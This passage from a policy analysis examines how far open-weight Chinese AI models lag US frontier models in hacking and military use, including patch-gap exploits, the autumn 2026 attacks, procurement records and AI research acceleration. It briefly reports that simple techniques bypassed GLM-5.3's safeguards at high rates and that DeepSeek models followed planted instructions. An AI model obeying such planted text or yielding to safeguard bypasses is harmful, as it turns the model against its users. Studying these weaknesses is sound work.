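| AISI, skill tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, skill tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Anthropic, exploit-building | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4–5 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
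| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–6 months |

AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July, while the cyber skill of models that anyone can download has risen. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the June model, but Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, so that result does not put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with the current frontier.

### The lag as preparation time

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can find and exploit a certain kind of flaw in April, and an open-weight model can do so in September, anyone with access to the closed model has five months to find and repair such flaws before attackers can use the open-weight model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never past those of the Claude models they tested.

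Anthropic tried to use this period by launching Project Glasswing when it announced Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The project gave selected defenders of important software access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

The number of serious flaws recorded in standard public lists rose at the same time. Across 21 large organisations, it was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

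It is less clear how much of this needed the best model. Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That can still save months, since people have to check each report before they repair anything.

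A flaw that someone has found is still dangerous until the owner writes a repair and users install it. Suppose that half of the users who have not yet installed a repair do so in every period of h months. The share still exposed t months after the repair comes out is then:

share exposed = 2^(−t/h)

The table uses invented installation speeds and assumes that defenders need two months to find a flaw and publish a fix. A five-month lag then leaves three months to install it, and an eight-month lag leaves six.

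| Time in which half the remaining users install | Exposed when a five-month lag ends | Exposed when an eight-month lag ends |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Two months | 35% | 13% |
| One year | 84% | 71% |

Three more months of lag matter most for the middle row, which might describe office software that staff update when they find time. A browser that updates itself is fairly safe with or without the extra months. A factory or power company that replaces its control software once in several years is exposed either way, so a comfortable lead protects it only slightly better than a narrow one.

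Publishing a repair also creates a danger, because it reveals where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits from Firefox repairs that developers had published but not yet sent to users. It succeeded for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

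A model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous if it works from a published patch, because it does not have to discover the flaw itself. Once a patch is public, users remain exposed until the update reaches them, however long the US lead is. Software makers can better protect them by delivering updates sooner.

Who gets early access also matters. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have the same defensive tools as a few chosen partners. The argument has some force, because many water companies and hospitals were never likely to be on Anthropic's list. But Z.ai gave its selected partners only about two weeks before it planned to publish the weights, while Glasswing's partners had months. Small teams therefore got a better tool at almost the same time as potential attackers did.

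### The attacks of autumn 2026

A few weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert argued that even an open release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and there was little public evidence of harm. A run of disclosures of critical flaws followed, including one in the software platform GitLab, and people began to call it Black October. By October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and now thought "fine" might undersell an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software. Lambert still distinguished this from a failure of public infrastructure, and noted that an exploit like the one for Firefox is only one stage of an attack.

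Government reports from the following weeks show that attacks rose along with the number of known flaws. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with access to models that resellers had obtained illicitly. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026) reported that on December 5 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide that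 had begun by October at the latest.

The release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August fits the timing of the increase, which is weak evidence that the model caused it. US models also became much better at hacking during 2026, and the British agency mentions resold access, which shows that attackers did not depend on downloaded weights. The Japanese figure counts all reported breaches of one type, and organisations may look harder for breaches when AI attacks are in the news. None of these figures measures how many attackers used a Chinese model.

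The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) had predicted more attacks on known flaws that owners had not repaired. If most of the autumn's attacks were of this kind, a model several months behind the frontier was good enough to carry them out, and a longer US lead would have prevented few of them.

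The tests are least informative about well-defended networks. The Last Ones has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The new ranges add antivirus software, but neither model completed the hardest one. An intelligence service that wants to enter a carefully maintained network cannot rely on old flaws and may get only one attempt. For such a service, the difference in July between no complete exploits in 41 tasks and about 20 could determine whether it gets in.

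## What military records show about use

Nobody publishes test scores for planning a campaign or judging an enemy's intentions, so public knowledge of military AI comes mostly from strategy documents, contracts, tenders, patents, research papers and news reports. These records give a fair idea of what officers want and what they have bought, but they rarely show how well a system worked. They almost never show whether a model several months older would have worked as well.

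### Which tasks need the best model

Remler (2026) says in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, that general models are most useful to armed forces for the slower, analytical work before and after an attack, such as combining intelligence reports, ranking targets, tracking supplies and assessing damage. The table applies this idea to six kinds of task and ranks them by how much a user would lose by having a model several months behind the frontier.

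| Task | Need for the best general model | Main reason | Basis for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations against well-defended networks | High | The newest models complete attacks that slightly older ones never finish | Evidence from tests, but little from real operations |
| Weapons research | High for unsolved problems, low for routine calculations | One good idea can be worth years, and scientists have time to check it | Judgement |
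| Operational planning | Medium to high | Plans have many dependent steps and an enemy who reacts, but staff can review them | Judgement, with indirect support from tests of long tasks |
| Intelligence analysis | Low for translating and sorting, higher for weighing conflicting reports | Most of the volume is routine | Evidence that both countries use or want it; judgement about the need |
| Logistics | Low | Accurate stock records and ordinary planning software matter more | Judgement |
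| Target recognition and drone control | Very low | Small, specialised models have to run on board | Evidence from military papers and hardware limits |

Chinese behaviour supports putting cyber operations first. Remler cites an Anthropic report about a hacker group, probably Chinese, that used Claude to run an almost fully automated campaign. The group risked Anthropic noticing and cutting it off, which suggests it found Chinese models less useful at the time. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September 2026 China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities.

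Skilled human hackers can still break into critical systems without an AI model that can run the operation alone. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), Chinese state-sponsored hackers had gained a foothold in US critical infrastructure by 2024. No public model at that time could have run such an operation alone.

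The evidence on intelligence analysis and planning is less direct. Remler judges Chinese models good enough for selective use in both, based partly on two programming tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, the leading Chinese models solved about 50% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 55%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 56.2%, above GPT-5.2's 54% but below Opus 4.6's 65%. Programming scores are a poor guide to this kind of work because an analyst has to weigh reports that an enemy may have faked, and neither test measures that. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's 2025 models often followed instructions planted in the material they were reading is probably more relevant.

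There is hardly any public evidence on how AI is used in weapons research. The Pentagon's Open Arsenal project is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", but it has published no results. A better model could speed up design, but engineers would still have to build and test the engine or warhead.

Target recognition and drone control come last because a frontier model does not fit on a drone. The memory needed just to hold a model's weights is:

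gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Even compressed to 4 bits each, MiniMax M4's 2.74 trillion parameters take up 1,370 gigabytes. Holding them would require 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each and together draw up to 12.6 kilowatts. At the same compression, a model with 13 billion parameters needs only 6.5 gigabytes. Instead of running a model on board, a drone could send its pictures to a large model elsewhere, but at 20 metres a second it would fly 40 metres during a two-second wait for the answer, and the enemy may jam the link.

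Chinese military researchers therefore shrink their models. According to a Reuters investigation carried by MyJoyOnline, a 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology describes an image-processing model small enough for drones. The model lets drones analyse live video and support targeting decisions after they lose contact with their operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a similar model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. A frontier model can help train these small models, but their quality also depends on good images of enemy ships and vehicles. Remler expects compression to eventually bring more of the frontier's abilities to the battlefield.

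### US strategy and use

On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. In it, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models in future. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that models do not reliably do what people intend.

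The strategy set up seven projects, each with six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, covers AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth evidently saw paperwork and closed databases as bigger obstacles than the models. He gave offices seven days to justify any refusal to share data with the AI office, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, objects that the budget did not match the strategy.

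The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives the Pentagon's three million staff access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By September, more than two million people, about two thirds of the staff, were using it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

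This is very fast adoption for such a large organisation, but it doesn't show that the US military needs the best model. The commercial models on the portal are approved for unclassified work. Much of that work is probably letters, summaries and slides, for which a model nearly as good as the best would be enough. Use on classified networks would be a better test, but the Pentagon does not publish figures for it.

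The best-known operational use was in the 2026 war with Iran. Remler relays reports that Claude models helped with targeting in the first 24 hours, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. If the reports are right, the US military trusted a frontier model with some of its most important work, but they do not show that it needed the newest one. They do not specify which version of Claude the military used, how many targets the model proposed or how often it was wrong, and planners had probably prepared much of the target list in advance. The model would also have been one part of a larger system, since the military mostly uses AI for intelligence and planning through platforms from companies such as Palantir.

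Use in the field is more limited. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows access only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so its models cannot go into weapons, sensors or equipment that troops carry. In March the Army announced ARIA, a project to develop AI that works with poor or no communications, but the project is still at an early stage.

The US lead may disappear for units that have to work offline, because they need the model's weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a Chinese unit can download one such as Kimi or GLM. Congress has banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek. A US unit therefore has to accept a weaker American open-weight model or find a developer willing to install a closed one on isolated machines.

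### The dispute with Anthropic

The US military can also lose access to a leading American model because of a dispute with its developer. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, and it won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The Cipher Brief reports that talks later broke down because Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given to an American company, and Anthropic sued.

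Hegseth's strategy had made such a conflict likely. It required the department to ensure within 180 days that AI contracts permitted "any lawful use", and to avoid models whose usage policies could limit lawful military operations. His position has some merit, because a commander who plans around a model needs to know that the supplier will not forbid part of the plan. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies replied that treating American developers as security risks was "a strategic gift to Beijing".

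In September the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon lost little in general ability at the time, since Claude Fable 5 was only 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's September list, or about three weeks of progress. The loss could be much larger on long projects. In November Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI has since released a newer version of Astra.

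The PLA is less exposed to this kind of dispute because developers cannot take back model weights they have published, and because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services.

### What the PLA has asked for

The PLA's modernisation strategy centres on what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, which means using AI throughout command, intelligence and weapons so that Chinese forces can decide and act faster than an opponent. Remler thinks faster decisions could shift the balance in a conflict over Taiwan. The doctrine explains why the PLA wants AI for planning and command, but it does not depend on any particular model.

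Procurement notices are more specific. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists several that the House committees cited in their November report:

| Date | Purpose | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that a military office network could adapt for local use | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
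| May 2026 | Writing software and building agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| July 2, 2026 | Writing and checking medical records, and helping with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 10, 2026 | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" at a cyber training range | DeepSeek |

The notices are good evidence that the PLA wants commercial models it can run on its own machines, but not that the systems exist or work. The May notice was only a request for comments, and the committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Published tenders also probably overrepresent routine work, such as medical records, because a military has good reason to buy its most sensitive systems in secret.

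The July 10 notice also suggests that PLA buyers do not always ask for the best Chinese model. Zhipu (Z.ai) had released GLM-5.2 more than three weeks earlier, and that model did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro in British tests of hacking skill. The unit may have had other reasons to prefer DeepSeek, or it may have written the specification before GLM-5.2 came out.

An annex to the House report describes a closer connection with Zhipu. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau is thought to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. From these visits the committees inferred, with "moderate confidence", that the bureau has a line of contact with Zhipu, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, with its much stronger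 hacking capabilities, also in August. The timing could be a coincidence, and an intelligence unit might also visit a leading AI company to ask about defence.

An earlier Reuters review in BusinessWorld covered patents, papers and PLA tenders. It found a dozen tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University applied for a patent that uses DeepSeek to help drone swarms choose how to deal with small, slow aircraft. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents had been built.

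Some of the claims are hard to take at face value. Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. The system would have had less than five milliseconds per scenario, far too little for a large language model to reason about each one unless many copies ran at once. Ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment. The figure for human planners is also doubtful, because it allows them only about 17 seconds per scenario.

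Many of the published projects also use old models. In June 2024, PLA-linked researchers described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama 2, which was 11 months old and had already been replaced by Llama 3 (Taipei Times, 2024). In 2025, PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, published a paper about using OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. The unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so it had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks.

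These choices suggest that the researchers did not need frontier models or could not get approval to use them. But academic papers can take a year or more to appear, so the PLA may have had better models by the time the papers came out.

Chinese patent applications describe a wide range of intended uses for AI in intelligence work. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found PLA patent applications for systems that write reports from public sources, process satellite images and extract events from text. In December 2024, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on material from human spies, intercepted signals and three other kinds of intelligence. Such a model would depend as much on the secret data as on the base model, and public benchmarks could not measure its value.

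### Military-civil fusion and its limits

China's policy of military-civil fusion, a national priority since 2017, is meant to give the PLA access to advances made by civilian companies and universities. Remler writes that no Chinese company could refuse a request from the party, although practical obstacles slow adoption.

Procurement data suggest that the policy has brought in new suppliers. Remler cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of companies and institutions that won AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. About 70% were non-traditional suppliers that reported no state ownership. That figure is a share of suppliers, not of spending, so traditional arms companies could still have received most of the money.

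The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military describes fusion more cautiously, as an "opportunity" for the PLA to use private companies' advances. The uses it lists for language models include programming for cyber operations, answering questions for military decision-makers and producing content for influence operations, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). The report came out in December 2025, but its finding that China had narrowed the performance gap concerns 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

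One obstacle in the records is security rules, which keep outside models away from classified material, as Unit 96941 found. Another is access to chips. Over two years, military-linked Chinese researchers filed 35 patent applications that referred to Nvidia's A100 chips and 15 that referred to Huawei's Ascend chips. A colonel who leads a PLA research centre told Reuters that US restrictions had affected its work "to some degree". Nvidia says China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military uses. That may be right for running models, which takes far fewer chips than training them, but Nvidia has an interest in playing the problem down.

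Corruption may be the most serious obstacle. By late 2024, investigations had removed dozens of generals, and at least 26 current or former managers of state arms suppliers were under investigation or had lost their posts. The US Department of Defense links corrupt procurement to equipment failures such as faulty lids on missile silos. In March 2024 He Weidong, then one of the PLA's two most senior generals, criticised poor equipment and false reports to the leadership, and a year later he was reportedly in detention. When suppliers and officers falsely report success, a signed contract for an AI command system is weak evidence that the system works. The department also thinks the anti-corruption campaign could make the PLA more effective in the long run.

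China may be stronger in machines than in models. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about adopting AI and putting it into physical products than about reaching the frontier first. The robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the PLA has used its armed robot dogs in drills. In a war fought with large numbers of cheap autonomous machines, each running a small model, factory output would matter more than a lag of several months in general models.

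### How fielding delays change the lead

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That does not follow if both sides are equally slow. Suppose that Chinese companies match a US model after L months, that the US military needs u months to put a newly released model into use, and that the PLA needs c months. The US military's lead is then:

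military lead = L + c − u

If both militaries take three years, the lead is still L months. The United States loses it only if its delay is at least L months longer than China's.

Recent US delays in deploying models have been long enough to matter. On December 22, 2025, the Pentagon announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil in "early 2026". On February 9, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would follow (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, the ChatGPT launch was due in early July (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026). Both models arrived on August 31 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

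Grok took just over eight months from announcement to launch, and ChatGPT took almost seven. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that pace, it advances by almost 8 points in the time ChatGPT took, which is more than the 5.2-point gap between the best US and Chinese models on September 1.

These delays are not a strict test of the 30-day target, which runs from a model's public release. They include the first approval of a new supplier, and later versions from the same supplier may arrive faster. Pentagon staff also had Gemini, a strong model, throughout.

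Classified networks have been slower to get new models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud. A delay that long would outlast even GPT-4's unusually long 14-month lead over Chinese models.

There are no comparable figures for the PLA. Norinco's vehicle suggests a Chinese arms maker can add a new model within about a month, at least for a public display. ChatBIT suggests 11 months, though it was a research project. The table combines these two rough limits with the US figures and a seven-month lag between US and Chinese companies.

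| US delay | US military lead if the PLA takes 1 month | US military lead if the PLA takes 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (the Pentagon's target) | 7 months | 17 months |
| 7 months (ChatGPT on GenAI.mil) | 1 month | 11 months |
| 8 months (Grok on GenAI.mil) | None | 10 months |
| 18 months (GPT-4 in the top-secret cloud) | China leads by 10 months | None |

The result depends far more on the two militaries' delays than on whether the companies' lag is six months or eight. A PLA delay of only one month seems unlikely for serious systems. In January 2026, a year after R1 came out, the PLA was still looking for servers for its command system that uses Qwen and DeepSeek. If the PLA's delay is usually closer to a year, the US military probably keeps a lead on unclassified networks even at its present speed. To keep a lead on top-secret networks, it would need to move much faster than it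 did with GPT-4.

Undisclosed information could change these findings in either direction. Hegseth's strategy refers to further projects in a classified annex, and the House report also has one. Either military may also get a model before the public does, which would make its delay negative. If the Cyberspace Force's visits to Zhipu gave it early access to GLM-5.3, the PLA could have started using that model for hacking before the weights were public.

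The first installation is also only part of the delay, because a model ages until the military replaces it. If a military takes d months to install each new model and replaces it every r months, the average age of the model in use is:

average age = d + r/2

A force that needs six months to approve each model but installs a new one every two months has a model that is seven months old on average. So does a force that installs a model within a month but replaces it only once a year. Once an update to a cloud model is approved, the Pentagon's suppliers can install it for all users at once. A PLA unit with isolated servers has to bring in and test each new set of weights, so it could start quickly and still fall behind later.

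## What strategic reasoning says a lead of months is worth

Military records rarely show what a newer AI model would have changed, so anyone valuing the lead has to argue from general ideas about how states compete.

### The near-parity argument

The case that near-parity is enough for business but not for security has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most commercial tasks have a level of quality beyond which a better model adds little.
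2. A security contest has an opponent, so each side's chance of success depends on its ability relative to the other's.
3. A small lead is therefore worth more in security than in business.

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, defends the first premise, arguing that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable. He says that some Qwen models small enough to run on an iPhone perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier. The second premise is a standard idea in international relations. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply it to AI, arguing that states have no higher authority to protect them and so try to preserve their power relative to rivals. But Graylin does not accept the conclusion, because he thinks armed forces need models that suit the task and have passed testing and certification, which are rarely the latest.

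The first premise holds for much commercial work, but it also holds for military paperwork, and some businesses, such as trading firms, have opponents too. The second premise is right about breaking into a defended network but wrong about some other parts of security. For example, a country that can certainly destroy an attacker's cities in retaliation gains little from doubling its missiles, so nuclear deterrence, like summarizing a support call, requires only a sufficient level of capability.

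Even where relative ability counts, the conclusion follows only if a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the result. Economists often describe contests with this formula:

chance that A wins = a^k / (a^k + b^k)

Here a and b are the two sides' abilities, and k sets how much the outcome depends on ability. k is high in chess and low where luck, numbers or geography matter more.

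| A's advantage in ability | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 52% | 62% |
| Twofold | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| 3.8-fold | 66% | 79% | Over 99% |

In the hacking tests of July 2026, the best US models completed about 20 of 41 exploits and Kimi K3 completed none, which suggests a high k for that skill. In a war over Taiwan, the quality of each side's general model would be one factor alongside ships, missiles, fuel and distance, so k would be much lower. The near-parity argument is therefore sound for some contests, mainly in cyber operations and perhaps intelligence, but weak as a claim about military power in general.

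### Capability in absolute terms

Remler thinks policy should not be based on who leads. He argues that if a Chinese system can run a cyber campaign by itself, it threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. He says policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the US lead grows and to defeatism when it shrinks. He would rather ask whether each new Chinese model has crossed a specific threshold of danger.

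Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and the Energy Department to run a classified programme of adversarial tests. When he wrote in June 2026, Commerce had published three assessments, all weeks or months after the models came out. The 72-hour target looks ambitious, since the British and American institutes needed a week after Kimi K3's launch to publish even a partial test of its hacking skills.

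Remler's argument is strongest for attacks on badly defended targets. A hospital that has not updated its software is no safer because a better American model exists.

But how dangerous a capability is depends on the defences against it, which depend partly on the lead. If defenders use a stronger model to find and repair flaws first, a Chinese model that would have been dangerous in April may achieve little in December. A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date. It can also be too lenient, since a model that fails today's test might pass after someone trains it further. Absolute tests are the better guide to the threat an ordinary hospital or water company faces. A security service deciding whether it can keep a rival out of its network also needs to know how the two sides' models compare.

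### Invention and adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends more on the spread of a technology than on its invention. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which take decades to change many industries. He argues that countries with many ordinary engineers who can apply these technologies gain the most from them. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States rose to economic leadership by spreading machine tools and mechanical engineering skills across its factories.

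Ding and Allan Dafoe extend this reasoning to war. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), they think countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Military strength would depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how much AI can speed up their manufacture.

Graylin makes this kind of argument in China's favour. He writes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. He also cites reports that US planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, for the operations against Iran in 2026. If the reports are right, the US military used a model that scores 130 on Epoch AI's index, while anyone in China had for about a year been able to download DeepSeek's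 R1, which scores 139.7. The US lead in models did not help in that case, although the military's older model was evidently useful.

The adoption theory does not clearly favour China, though. Running models for a whole economy takes chips, and the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Software also spreads faster than machine tools did. The Pentagon's AI portal reached two million weekly users within nine months of its launch, so adoption may not take decades as it did in Ding's historical cases.

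Better models can also speed up adoption. An organisation has to redesign its procedures around a model that often fails, but it could hand a whole job to one that reliably works out what to do. So a country with better models might need fewer engineers to put them to use. Ding's theory is most convincing about economic strength over many years and about wars that consume large numbers of weapons. It applies much less to an operation where one successful intrusion is enough.

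### Research done by AI

The third rival view is that a lead of months could become decisive if AI models did most of the research on their successors. The leader's better models would then produce still better ones before the follower caught up.

Hendrycks and colleagues call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion". In their illustration, one AI researcher works at 100 times the pace of a human, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Even if AI development as a whole became only ten times as fast, a seven-month lag would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. They think the first country to fully automate AI research might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely.

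The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year.

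The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, which matters here because the US lead depends on the whole American frontier, not on one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check that evidence.

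Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Only the unreleased models rule this out.

### What faster progress does to a seven-month lag

Time horizons show how much a constant lag is worth at different speeds. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025. If the lag is L months and the horizon doubles every d months, the leader's horizon is longer than the follower's by a factor of:

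ratio = 2^(L/d)

| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 18 hours | 2.2 | 12 hours |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 13.5 hours | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 10 hours | 6.9 | 4 hours |

The same seven-month lead therefore gives almost twice as large a multiple as it did on the old trend. The difference could matter in practice, because The Last Ones, the simulated company network in the British tests, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, a figure between 7 and 27 hours. However, a model's horizon in software work may not match its horizon in hacking.

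The ratio is more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With such an error, the 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. Equal multiples of task length are also not always equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of two and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. A fourfold lead at seven hours is therefore probably a bigger achievement than a fourfold lead at five minutes was.

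Real work may show a smaller difference than either figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Current models find tasks that need judgement harder still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of both research and intelligence work.

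### Whether the lag itself would grow

A fourfold difference in time horizon is large, but it is not permanent dominance. That would require the leader to speed up while the follower sped up much less or not at all. Suppose both sides' horizons double every seven months, the follower is seven months behind, and the leader's pace then doubles.

| Follower | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
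| Doubles its pace seven months after the leader | 7-month lag, 4-fold difference in horizon | 7-month lag, 4-fold difference |
| Stays at the old pace | 9.5-month lag, 6.6-fold difference | 15.5-month lag, 22-fold difference |

Chinese companies are trying to get the same speed-up. In *Import AI 465*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes two demonstrations of Kimi K3. In one, the model wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips. The compiler matched or beat established tools on the benchmarks it supported. In the other, the model designed a small chip by itself in a 48-hour run. Moonshot did not say that it had used any of this to build its own models, but other Chinese developers can download Kimi K3 and try. The first row of the table therefore seems closer to the present situation than the second, although shortages could keep Chinese research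 from speeding up as much.

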